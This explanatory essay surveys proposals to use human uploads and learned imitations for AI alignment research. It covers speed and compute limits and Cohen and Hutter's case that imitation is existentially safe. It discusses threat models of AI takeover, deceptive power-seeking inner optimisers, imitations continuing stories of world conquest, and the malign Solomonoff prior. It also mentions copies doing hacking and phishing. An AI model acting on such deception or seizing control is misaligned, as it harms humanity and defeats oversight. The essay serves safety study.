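# Uploaded and Imitated Humans as Alignment Researchers, and When They Would Be Safe

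## What uploads, simulations and learned imitations are

An upload is software that behaves as a particular human would because it runs a close copy of the workings of that human's brain. A learned imitation is a model trained on records of what humans do to act as they would, without copying the brain's structure. Nobody has uploaded a human yet, but rough learned imitations are common. For example, a language model that finishes a sentence as its writer might have is one. Several writers on AI safety have proposed using uploads or very good imitations of human researchers to work on AI alignment, because people could copy these programs and run them faster than a human thinks. Others reply that a slightly inaccurate copy would be dangerous, and some say the same of an exact copy.

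Alignment research tries to find out how to build AI systems that pursue what people want, especially when the systems are more capable than the people. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines success as building the dangerous kind of superintelligent AI, avoiding a bad form of AI takeover, and being able to gain a significant part of the benefits. Those who want copied researchers think the field is short of time and people. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, most research that helps to point an AI at a goal probably also makes AI more capable, so a science of AI would make it more powerful long before solving alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem, and *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, from the same series, includes whole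 brain emulation among the possible future sources of labour. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay in favour of the idea, mentions a hundredfold speed-up of alignment research.

The technical literature goes back to a workshop at Oxford in May 2007. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) followed, setting out a roadmap of what copying a brain would require but leaving aside ethics and social effects. Ten years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested that agents trained by imitation might serve as "research assistants" for other alignment work, though imitation would probably not be competitive in the long run. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) worked out a way to imitate a human in an environment that never resets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considered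 how to get research out of language models by having them predict it. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) returned to the roadmap and found substantial progress, most of it in worms, fish and flies.

### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would over long periods. The person is called the original, and the resulting person-like system is called the upload. Making an upload requires a scan of the brain, a model of neurons and a computer.

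For the scan, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image them finely enough to follow single nerve fibres. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that this would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then identifies the neurons and connections in the images, and modellers write mathematical rules for how each kind of part responds to signals and changes with experience. A computer has to store and run the resulting model, along with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that recordings of activity in living brains are also needed, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how the neurons fire.

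Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that whole brain emulation doesn't require a theory of thought, only knowledge of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. If they are right, engineers could reproduce a researcher's judgement and decency in software without understanding either, which is much of the attraction for people worried about alignment. This depends on what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail coarser than atoms, a modeller can replace everything finer with a summary and lose nothing that matters to behaviour. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

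They also distinguish emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, f the rule that carries it to the next moment given inputs I, and g the rule that turns the state into behaviour O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A program has a state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as the brain's rule f when the states of the two systems are matched one to one. The strict definition is too demanding because brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise in the brain itself, so that the upload does something the original might have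 done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a language model trained on one person's diary. It may catch her style and opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to fix the state of the brain that wrote it. (Writers on alignment are often looser, and call any running model of a person a simulation.)

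A partial brain emulation is a program that reproduces some of the brain's useful mechanisms without amounting to a person. Even a complete emulation can be a poor likeness of its original. Claims about fidelity, the closeness of a copy to its original, mean little unless they specify how it is measured and in what range of situations. For example, a copy might match its original perfectly in small talk but not at all under threat.

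### Learned imitation

Suppose a colleague emails a researcher to ask whether she can review a draft by Friday, and her recorded reply begins with "Sorry". In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter describe a training step that would use this record as follows. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, takes the email as input and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose it gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.20. A common way to score the prediction is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, where lower is better. The training algorithm then changes the adjustable numbers slightly to make "Sorry" more probable. If the probability rises to 0.25, the score falls to about 1.39. The algorithm repeats this step a vast number of times, across other words, emails and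 people.

A good score is only a means to the aim Cohen and colleagues describe, which is for events to unfold much as they would have if the human had been acting the whole time. A single mistake can upset that. If an imitation answers a review request with "Of course" where the human would have written "Sorry", every later message in the thread follows from an agreement she never made. Good scores in training are also weak evidence of what a model will do out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in its training data.

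In the scheme just described, the network stops learning when training ends, but a human researcher keeps learning from failed proofs. Learning while a system is in use is called continual learning. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* lists a good theory of how continual learning generalises as one of the requirements for running an imitation safely for long.

### Running, predicting and sampling

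The email to the researcher also helps to separate three activities that people often confuse.

Someone who runs a model of her puts the email in front of it. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* pictures a simulated person with a virtual computer and an inbox, who reacts to what arrives just as the real one would. The upload reads the message, recalls that she has promised Friday to her son, and types an apology. One run gives one reply, and afterwards the upload remembers having sent it. (Whether it feels anything is a question for philosophy, as Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* observes of a simulated person who burns a hand.)

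Someone predicting her reply gives each possibility a probability, such as 70 per cent that she declines, 25 that she accepts and 5 that she never answers. A secretary could do this from knowing her habits, with no insight into her thinking, so a rough prediction can be much easier than running her. A detailed prediction is harder. If her reply has thirty words, and each could have gone either of two ways with equal chance, there are 2³⁰ possible replies, about a billion. An upload produces one of them per run, so using it to estimate how probable her actual reply was would mean running it billions of times and counting how often that reply appeared. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes the general point that prediction is harder than generation, and raises the worry that training for prediction could therefore favour something smarter than the person predicted. The difference in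 difficulty disappears if her circumstances fully determine what she writes.

Prediction also has a different target, which is whatever will arrive in the colleague's inbox. If the researcher is on holiday, the correct prediction is an automatic out-of-office message, and if she lets an AI assistant answer her mail, it is the assistant's text. Hubinger and colleagues think of a language model as a predictor of the world as it appears in text collected from the internet, and they regard the AI case as potentially fatal. Users who ask such a model for future alignment research may get its prediction of what a malign AI would have written.

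Sampling means drawing one reply at random according to the predicted probabilities, so in the example about seventy of every hundred replies drawn would decline. Language models do this one word at a time. The model predicts the next word, the program draws one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. A comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes a similar definition of "simulator", a predictive model from which one samples repeatedly. The output reads like an email from her, though nothing in the process may ever have represented a promise to a son. Researchers have encountered this difference in practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes how Park and his colleagues first gave 25 AI agents short fictional biographies. The agents believably went to work, cooked and planned a party. Park says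 that agents used to test policies need to be more than believable, and the group went on to build agents that had to be accurate.

A learned imitation learns by predicting and acts by sampling. Whether it also runs a model of the person internally is an open question. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a capable language model might be, among other things, a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of humans, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. The deceptive agent would be an inner optimiser, a process inside a trained model that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the training objective. One proposal tries to make the imitation run a model of the person. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the model receives recordings from the human's brain along with the emails, which makes her next action easy to predict. The recordings then grow increasingly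 out of date, so the model has to continue the brain's computation by itself. If that succeeded, imitation would gradually become uploading.

### Possible humans

The simulated researcher need not be a real person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" one, which has the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn but isn't any particular person. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, by its own account very speculative, proposes growing a simulated nervous system from the start of its development, which would remove the need for a scan. Learned imitations can more easily represent people who don't exist. Developers who have trained a model on the writing of millions can ask it how a logician who grew up in Lagos, took a doctorate in Toronto and has spent five years on alignment would respond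 to the email. This woman may not exist, but the model replies as a typical person with her upbringing and training would.

Without an original for comparison, fidelity can only mean that the behaviour falls within the range of people with that history. This may be enough for a laboratory, which needs a decent and able researcher, not a particular person. But it is harder to check, because there is no original to ask whether she would have sent a given email. Uploads of real people end up in a similar position, since by the softer test of emulation, an upload that has run for a year is someone the original might have become.

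### Two senses of existential safety

A system is existentially safe in the narrow sense if it is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter use this sense when they argue that an advanced imitation of humans would probably not seize total control and then cause or allow everyone to die. To be existentially safe in the broad sense, a system must also be very unlikely to cause a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example through a tyranny that never ends.

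*Alignment as uploading with more steps* imagines an upload that has become the sole power in the world and carefully protects its original. Suppose it also keeps everyone else safe, fed and healthy, but never gives up control. It passes the narrow test because humanity survives, but it fails the broad one. Permanent control is more plausible for software than for a human dictator. Digital people need not age or die, as Cold Takes points out, and whoever runs a virtual society could program it to reset to an earlier state each time somebody new came to power. The same mechanism could permanently protect human rights, so permanence is not harmful in itself. A system can also be safe in both senses without being useful, as a program that answers every email with a blank page would be.

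### Where the writers disagree

Cohen and Hutter expect a highly advanced imitation to be hard to tell from a human, and one that ended humanity would clearly have failed to imitate a human. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* takes the same general direction but says that imitation with very large neural networks is probably unsafe by default. The question between them is how much error a copy can have, and whether that error is likely to affect its competence or its values.

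With an exact copy, the dispute is over how much it would change. The same author is confident that a typical upload would care at least a little about its original, but expects its state of mind to move away from the original's over time unless someone takes countermeasures. The author also grants that a person run ten thousand times faster than everything else might go insane. Value drift is a change in what an agent cares about that its earlier self would not endorse. A commenter on *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* objects that simulated people could copy and modify themselves until they were no longer much like humans. The proposal's defender replies that they would still be safer than the alternatives.

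*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* holds that even a perfect imitator does only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and reliability. No source has yet produced the alignment research that people most want. How closely today's models match the people they imitate, and in which situations, has to be measured. Attempts at uploading may also do harm before they succeed. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project which solved anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would mostly speed up the AI that the uploads were meant to make safe.

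## The case for running copies of alignment researchers

The argument for putting uploads to work on alignment is short enough to set out as a list:

1. A faithful copy of a good alignment researcher has that researcher's values and skill.
2. People can speed up software, copy it and restart it from a saved state.
3. Alignment research lacks researcher time, and the copies would supply it before anyone builds dangerous AI.
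4. So the copies would finish the research sooner than their originals, and do it no worse.

Anyone who would trust a particular researcher with the alignment problem has the same reasons to trust an exact copy of her, at least while the copy lives and works much as she does. The copy doesn't have to be cleverer or kinder than she is. The argument also applies to learned imitations to the extent that they are faithful, but the people who developed it had uploads in mind.

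### Salamon and Shulman's talk

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman made an early version of this case in 2011, when they worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI (2014), their talk at the AGI-11 conference that year was joint work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of abilities that a human has. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon first explained why AGI would be so disruptive. Its owners could copy it as fast as they copy files, run it faster than a brain, avoid many disputes among workers by using copies of a single mind, and have it improve its own design. She thought this was dangerous because most changes on that scale would kill people, and because few of the values an AI might have would lead it to leave human arrangements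 in place.

Salamon argued that uploads would have most of the same powers, and that people would roughly know their values. She said an upload would "maybe" care what happens to humans, and accompanied this with a picture of marching soldiers.

Salamon thought that any world, with or without uploads, would end in extinction, totalitarianism, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. On this view, the case for uploads depends on whether a period with them makes a good ending more likely. She thought it probably would, and much of her reasoning concerned arms races, in which developers have an incentive to give up safety for speed.

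She said the United States built the nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If an AI developer with a lead that long were the first to make uploads, and had enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. At a hundred times human speed, they would have 400. Even a six-week lead would give the faster uploads more than a century.

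Some precautions could be ready before the first upload runs, since people already know a good deal about how humans behave. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, proposed using psychology to choose whom to copy, and mechanism design to plan the institutions in which the uploads would work. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people serve their own interests best by doing what the rule-maker wants. For example, a laboratory might reward uploads for finding errors in one another's proofs, and plant a few errors to see who reads carefully. Her abstract also mentions an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, in which the vast majority of participants believed that whole brain emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The poll is weak evidence, because people who attend such workshops are not a representative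 sample of experts.

A laboratory could save an upload's state on a morning when she is rested and absorbed in a problem, and return her to it whenever her work gets worse. It could also test the same saved person many times, with small variations, before giving her a responsible job. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. She called the picture dystopic and allowed that moral objections might prevent it. She argued that uploads would have some advantages even without these practices. They might take a longer view because they need not die, and they might take the risks of the next radical change in technology more seriously because they had lived through one.

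Computers would also seem slower to them. If an experimental AI prints one page a minute, an upload running at a thousand times human speed would have nearly 17 hours to study each page before the next appears. Several copies could share the work. Salamon argued that this advantage would last because uploads speed up along with the hardware. She cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, and said that for uploads the drop would stop. If chips become ten times faster, the AI and the uploads watching it both run ten times faster, so the uploads have as long as before to think about each step the AI takes.

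### Running researchers faster instead of slowing AI

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) returned to the argument in a written dialogue about a plan for making human uploads before 2040. The participants were the researcher known as davidad, who proposed the plan, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, who writes as jacobjacob. According to jacobjacob, people who want AI to go well seem to have two options: slow general AI progress, or speed up alignment research relative to it by making the researchers more productive. He presented uploading as a third option, which would give researchers many more hours to think without making each hour more productive. He compared this to OpenAI's Superalignment proposal for an automated alignment scientist, and thought an upload might plausibly come with a better guarantee of good values than a language model.

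Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs 40 more years of research at the present pace and that somebody will build dangerous AI in ten. Governments could close the gap by delaying that AI by 30 years. Otherwise, researchers could become four times as productive or run four times as fast, but a fourfold speed is enough only if the faster researchers start today. The later they start, the faster they have to run. If the first uploads arrive at the end of the ninth year, they have one year to do the remaining 31 years of work, so they have to run at 31 times human speed.

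In the discussion below the dialogue, davidad wrote that he doesn't think uploading "saves the world", which is part of why he no longer pursues it. Uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Brains store much of what they learn by changing the connections between neurons (synaptic plasticity), and the simulation might not reproduce those changes. The upload could then resemble H.M., a patient who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery.

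The commenters disagreed about how much this would matter. One suspected that an upload of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, scanned at the door of the exam room, would do about as well in the exam as the student. Another replied that the student had done most of the relevant learning in the weeks and months before. On this view, a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not build new knowledge on new knowledge would still know a lot of string theory, but would not write groundbreaking papers about it.

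The second commenter's point raises a serious problem for Salamon's arithmetic. Over 4,000 years, an upload without lasting memory would work well over a million days, remembering nothing from one to the next. Those days might still add up to progress if researchers can break hard problems into pieces small enough for someone who knows nothing of the rest. The hypothesis that they can is called factored cognition, and davidad was very unsure whether it is true. If it is false, a copy needs continual learning as well as its original's values and present knowledge.

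### Speed and copies

Copying a researcher and speeding her up both increase the amount of research, but only speeding her up allows a longer line of thought in the same calendar time. If N copies each run at s times human speed for T calendar years, together they do N × s × T researcher-years of work, but no line of thought can be longer than s × T years. In one calendar year, a hundred copies at human speed would do 100 researcher-years of work, as would one copy at a hundred times human speed, but the longest possible line of thought would be one year for the hundred copies and 100 years for the single fast copy.

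Copies are enough if the work divides easily, as when a hundred copies check a hundred proofs or look for flaws in a hundred AI systems. They help less where each step depends on the last. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* recounts the view of Nate Soares of MIRI that some theoretical work seems to require a researcher to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. If the hardest parts of alignment are like this, one researcher who thinks ten times faster might finish them in a tenth of the time, but ten equally gifted researchers working at normal speed will not.

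Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that technological progress in general depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to divide, coordinate and combine the work. In the essay's example, improving a robot factory is likely to take several rounds of finding a change, making it and testing it. Extra staff cannot remove the time these rounds take unless they have something like an accurate simulator in which to test many changes at once.

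A hundred copies of one person, unlike a hundred strangers, would need no briefing, because they would all remember the same project up to the moment of copying. Salamon also expected fewer coordination problems among copies. But they would share the same blind spots, so if the original would overlook a flaw in a proof, a hundred copies may well overlook it too.

Running uploads faster also leaves less hardware for running more of them. A commenter on the davidad dialogue took the world's total computing capacity to be roughly 10²² operations per second and compared it with the requirements in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. If simulating the pulses that neurons send one another is enough, all the world's computers could run fewer than 10,000 uploads. If a simulation also has to follow each neuron's electrical behaviour in detail, they could run at most one. The commenter does not mention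 any speed-up. At a thousand times the speed, the 10,000 uploads would become ten. The world has more chips now, and more efficient simulations may be possible, but a plan that assumes both huge speeds and huge numbers needs enough computing power for the speed-up multiplied by the number of copies.

Another commenter guessed that a single upload able to talk as fast as GPT-4 would need 300,000 times GPT-4's hardware, then admitted a tenfold error in the synapse count. The corrected figure is 30,000 times, or about $3 billion at the commenter's price of $100,000 per machine. Every factor in this estimate is a guess, but if it is roughly right, early uploads would be a very expensive way to buy researcher-years. At $300,000 a year, the same money would pay for 10,000 researcher-years from ordinary humans, though they could not fit a century of sequential thought in before a deadline.

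### The limit set by experiments

A fast mind still has to wait for whatever happens at ordinary speed. Suppose a project would take a human two years of experiments and eight years of thinking. A mind a thousand times faster would do the thinking in about three days, but the experiments would still take two years, so it would finish the project only about five times faster. Doubling its speed would save another day and a half.

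In general, if a share e of the project runs at ordinary speed and the mind is s times faster than a human's, it finishes the whole project sooner by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s).

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The factor cannot exceed 1/e, however fast the mind is. The table gives the factor for minds of three speeds.

| Share of the project at ordinary speed | Mind 10 times faster | Mind 100 times faster | Mind 1,000 times faster |
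|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

If a fifth of safety research consists of experiments that run at ordinary speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give uploads running a thousand times faster than humans only enough time for a project that would take humans about 20 years. The uploads would experience 4,000 years, but they would spend nearly all of them waiting, or thinking about experiments they could not yet run.

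This is probably too pessimistic, because the share of research that requires experiments is not fixed. Researchers with centuries to spare could run many tests at once, design each one far more carefully, and replace some of them with theory. Purely mathematical alignment research might need almost no experiments. But a large part of current alignment research consists of training and testing AI models, and uploads would be held back by computers that are slow relative to them. A one-day training run would feel like nearly three years to an upload running a thousand times faster than a human. She could watch a relatively slow AI more closely, but she would also wait much longer to find out how the next one behaves. Salamon's argument therefore works best if the missing research is mostly theory and the remaining experiments can run in parallel.

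### Whether more time would solve alignment

The argument also assumes that time is what alignment research lacks. A commenter on the davidad dialogue disagreed, though without opposing uploads. The commenter argued that faster researchers would not be enough, but that uploading should also make it possible to upgrade them, which would be hard but would probably work. Someone replied that a community of researchers without upgrades seemed likely to be capable of solving alignment in a hundred years, if the problem has a solution. The response was a guess that such a community would settle on a "plausible-sounding non-solution" and, after the hundred years, kill everyone by relying on it.

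The guess is probably Yudkowsky's, and it fits his published views. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports in a footnote that he and Soares believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, but should first enhance people, for instance by uploading them, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. So Yudkowsky and Salamon can both favour uploads but disagree about their purpose, with Salamon counting on their speed and Yudkowsky on the chance to make better minds.

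Neither the guess nor the more hopeful view it responds to came with much argument, but a simple model shows how the guess could be right. Suppose that in each year of work a research community has a 1 per cent chance of finding a real solution and a 4 per cent chance of convincing itself of a false one, and that it stops when either happens. After five years, there is about a 4 per cent chance that it has a real solution and an 18 per cent chance that it has a false one; otherwise it is still looking. After a hundred years, the figures are about 20 and 79 per cent, and a thousand more years would change them very little. Given enough time, the community will almost certainly settle on an answer, but the chance that the answer is right depends on how likely the researchers are to succeed compared with how likely they are to fool themselves.

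In this model, speed still helps if somebody is going to build dangerous AI in five years whatever happens, because a 20 per cent chance of a real solution is much better than a 4 per cent chance. Speed does harm if people would have held back without an answer, and a false one gives them the confidence to go ahead. In practice, the chances are unlikely to stay constant, because researchers learn from mistakes and a community with a century to spare could re-examine an answer it had accepted. Another commenter asked why a hundred years would not be enough for the researchers to see that most approaches would fail, if Yudkowsky can already see it. Possibly a few of them would see it and the rest would outvote them.

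So it matters whom the laboratory copies. Commenters asked whether the guess applied to a community drawn only from the best tenth of alignment researchers, or to one made up entirely of copies of Yudkowsky. Careful selection could lower the chance of a convincing mistake, and saved states would let a laboratory observe a candidate in many trials before relying on her. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wanted the first widely used emulations to be mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population, but a researcher with all of these good qualities can still believe a bad proof.

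There may also be few people to select from. A scan that cuts up the brain kills the original, and a sceptic commenting on the dialogue expected the volunteers to be unusual people, some of them dangerous fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers, and people who are dying anyway. The sceptic granted that some people would volunteer, but replied that volunteers must also be able to contribute to the research, which leaves an uncomfortably narrow choice.

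A laboratory could instead let the uploads improve themselves. Salamon described a crude way to do this, which is to vary an upload's biology or education and copy whichever version works best. The commenter who had put more faith in a hundred years of research added that fast researchers could do anything slower ones could have done, including working out how to upgrade themselves. If so, the disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about what the uploads should do first. But Salamon also warned that brains can quickly become inhuman once people start to edit them. The uploads would have to judge whether an altered mind still had its original's values, and they could settle on a plausible but wrong answer to that question too.

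The uploads might also use their time to prevent dangerous AI instead of aligning it. One commenter asked whether the guess assumed that somebody would build AGI after the hundred years. Another saw uploading mainly as a way to outpace AI, arguing that an unaligned AI could not crush people who were smarter and faster than it and had the same digital resources. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation that raises its own intelligence and then "somehow" stops AGI from killing everyone.

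The difficult part is how it would do this. The sceptic who doubted the volunteers observed that humanity already has a perfectly effective strategy, not building strong AGI, but will not adopt it universally. People could ignore good advice from uploads just as easily. Will Aldred, commenting on MIRI's update, suggested that campaigns for a pause and research on uploading could support each other. He argued that if the pause is likely to be short or fragile, the uploading field should start growing now so that enough researchers are ready to use the pause.

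Persuasion, like experiments, stays slow even when uploads think faster. At a thousandfold speed, uploads could do a hundred years of thinking in about five weeks, but the governments and companies that would have to agree to a halt would still make decisions at human speed. Uploads who could not wait for that agreement would have to impose the halt themselves. This would require far more power than a research job gives them, and far more trust in the values of the people copied than a research job requires.

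## The case that learned imitations of humans are existentially safe

In a short 2019 post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen suggested that learned imitations of humans might be able to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and that they would be fairly safe to run. The post led to a long debate about cost and accuracy. In 2025, he and Marcus Hutter published a general argument that advanced imitations would probably not cause human extinction, with replies to six arguments that they would.

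### A household at a keyboard

Cohen's method starts with a group of people living in a house with a computer. Experimenters show them images, videos and audio files, and they type responses. Each response is an action, and whatever they see or hear between two actions is an observation. A learning program then uses the record to estimate the household's policy, meaning the probability of each possible next action after any history. Cohen wants happy people who sincerely try to follow instructions. They can take turns at the keyboard, so the imitation always copies someone well rested.

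In the idealised version, which assumes unlimited computing power, the program considers a large set of candidate policies that includes the true one, and picks the most probable candidate given the record. Once the experimenters are satisfied, they freeze the policy. A frozen policy is quick to run because the computer no longer tracks the other candidates, and the experimenters can run many copies much faster than a human thinks. In the discussion below *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen lists work that the copies might do, including watching computers and individuals, writing code, making money, hacking, phishing and managing other imitations. He admits that someone would still have to persuade every serious AI laboratory to give up superhuman AGI and use only imitations.

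With several households, the experimenters would label each observation with the household that received it. The program could then learn from everybody's records without blending the households into an average one. To get an answer like household 2's, the experimenters would put its label in front of the question.

Cohen also describes a version that continues to learn. Before each action, the program estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the humans do, and asks them if the estimate is above a set threshold. Suppose a stranger asks the household for money, and the program considers two candidate policies equally probable. If one gives a 90 per cent chance that the household pays and the other gives 10 per cent, the household's answer would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which candidate is right, so the program should probably ask. If both give 50 per cent, the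 answer would provide no information about that, and the program can choose at random. The program therefore asks when it hasn't learned enough about the humans, not just because they are unpredictable.

A commenter pointed out that if the program in this version draws on a different candidate for each action, it could give two contradictory weather reports in a row. Cohen's fix was to have the program keep to one candidate until the humans next step in, although after that it could still contradict what it had said earlier. Another worry, which Wei Dai pressed at length, was that imitations accurate enough to be safe would cost more than dangerous AI.

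### Why extinction would be a bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter published their general argument in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. It concerns an advanced supervised learner, a program that learns from examples of correct answers, which in this case are human actions. To cause extinction in the way they consider, the system would have to gain such complete control that everyone else was defenceless, and then kill people or let them die. No human has ever had such control, and very few who had it would accept extinction. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, which an advanced imitation is not supposed to be. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation has to defend every step of the argument with unusual care.

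This gives imitation an advantage over other ways of training AI. More training makes an imitation of a decent person more like that person, whereas a system rewarded for making money gets better at making money, even if that harms other people. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen adds that a model of a human with no concern for human life would be extremely inaccurate, and that small or moderate errors about values do not seem likely to end the world. He also expects imitations to share the human tendency to pursue goals lazily and with common sense. These arguments do not establish how large the errors would be in practice.

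When a preprint appeared on a forum in 2024, one commenter who agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion objected that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, so history does not show what people would do if they could. Someone replied that most people given $10 million would take few risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The first commenter would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without other people's consent, given the chance.

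The critic is right that the history is evidence about people with ordinary abilities, which a thousand copies thinking a thousand times faster than a human do not have. However, the argument also relies on the claim that few humans would accept extinction, which is much harder to dispute. As the critic's opponent observed, even a selfish ruler usually wants other people around, if only for their praise.

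The commenter's other objection was that some people do want extinction, or at least the deaths of billions, with radical environmentalists and religious extremists as examples. The argument therefore depends on whom the developers imitate. Imitating a household chosen for its good nature would probably be safe, but a model that has learned from much of the internet can imitate many kinds of people, and someone could ask it to imitate a dangerous one.

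Cohen's 2019 plan also fits awkwardly with the later argument, which treats total control as one of two signs of bad imitation. Imitations that policed the whole world would have something close to total control, so their safety would depend almost entirely on their unwillingness to let humanity die. That unwillingness would make them existentially safe in the narrow sense, but they could still impose a permanent tyranny.

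### Wrong explanations of human behaviour

Cohen and Hutter restate each of the six opposing arguments before answering it. They describe the originals as unreviewed but influential, and note that two of the people behind them, Paul Christiano and Gwern Branwen, claim only that their scenarios are possible or worth discussing. Humans produced the records, but three of the arguments suppose that training might settle on some other explanation of them.

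David Krueger argued in 2019 that imitations could be dangerous because learning programs tend to prefer simple explanations. "Get the draft reviewed by the best possible means" is a simpler description than "get the draft reviewed as this researcher would", because describing her methods requires including her habits and limits. If some of the recorded actions happen to be very good, a program might explain them as the work of an ideal planner. In similar situations later, the imitation would do what is best for the goal instead of what a human would do. The best way to ensure almost any goal is achieved may involve taking control of everybody who could interfere.

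Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted optimally in this sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working hard, but she is not taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. They add that a program has to explain all of its records together. An explanation in which a human produced most of the actions and an ideal planner produced a few is more complicated than one in which a human produced them all.

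An example with invented numbers illustrates the strength of this reply. Suppose the ideal-planner explanation is ten bits shorter than the human one, so the program initially assigns it about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times the probability. The researcher then sends her reviewer one polite reminder, gets no answer and gives up. If a human would do this with a probability of one in ten and an ideal planner with a probability of one in a million, this observation favours the human explanation by a factor of 100,000. The human explanation is then about 100 times more probable than the ideal-planner one.

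Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument" in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, but he was unsure how decisive it was. He was thinking of a neural network, which doesn't keep a list of hypotheses and cross them off. Such a network might learn to plan in a sudden leap and learn the limits of human planning only later, with a dangerous period in between. That period would probably be harmless while the network only assigned probabilities to recorded actions, since nobody would be carrying out its plans. The reply to Krueger therefore succeeds unless developers stop training the network too early or use it in situations where the records never taught it those limits.

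Branwen argues that an imitation trained on text might mistake its own recent output for the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It would then continue the story as such stories usually go, with the AI taking over the world, and in doing so would actually take over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitation has no reason to interpret its situation this way unless someone deliberately starts such a story. They cite ChaosGPT, a language model whose user gave it destructive goals. Even then, the system would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can write that the AI "seized the power grid", but writing it wouldn't make it happen, even if their keyboards were connected to the internet.

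This reply works well against the worry that the story ends with the villain conquering the world, which a human author may not know how to do. It works less well against smaller harms earlier in the story, because many human authors know how to write a convincing fraudulent email or a program that steals passwords. If an imitation's text went straight to a working computer, a villain in its story could do whatever harm its author knew how to do, quickly and in many copies. The reply also assumes that humans wrote all the training text. A model trained partly on text from more capable AI systems might continue the story with more skill than a human author has.

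Christiano's 2016 argument is much stranger. It is easiest to state for an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter programs. This weighting is the Solomonoff prior, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents a longer version of the argument. Some of the programs simulate worlds containing intelligent beings. These beings might guess that a predictor somewhere is consulting a simulation of them and broadcast data that resembles human behaviour, so that the predictor gives weight to the program simulating their world. At a well-chosen moment they would broadcast a "mistake". The predictor would output it as a human action, which might lead people to build an AI that serves the beings.

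Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation will always be more probable than this one. To reproduce the data by luck, the beings would have to choose at random among important and exploitable worlds, then among places in those worlds. A predictor could instead suppose, without the beings, that the data come from a random place in a random important and exploitable world. They argue that the beings add complexity because intelligent creatures would not necessarily do any of this. It would take a lot of resources, the beings could never check that it worked, and the benefit is very abstract. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should also believe that a demon is producing their own experiences.

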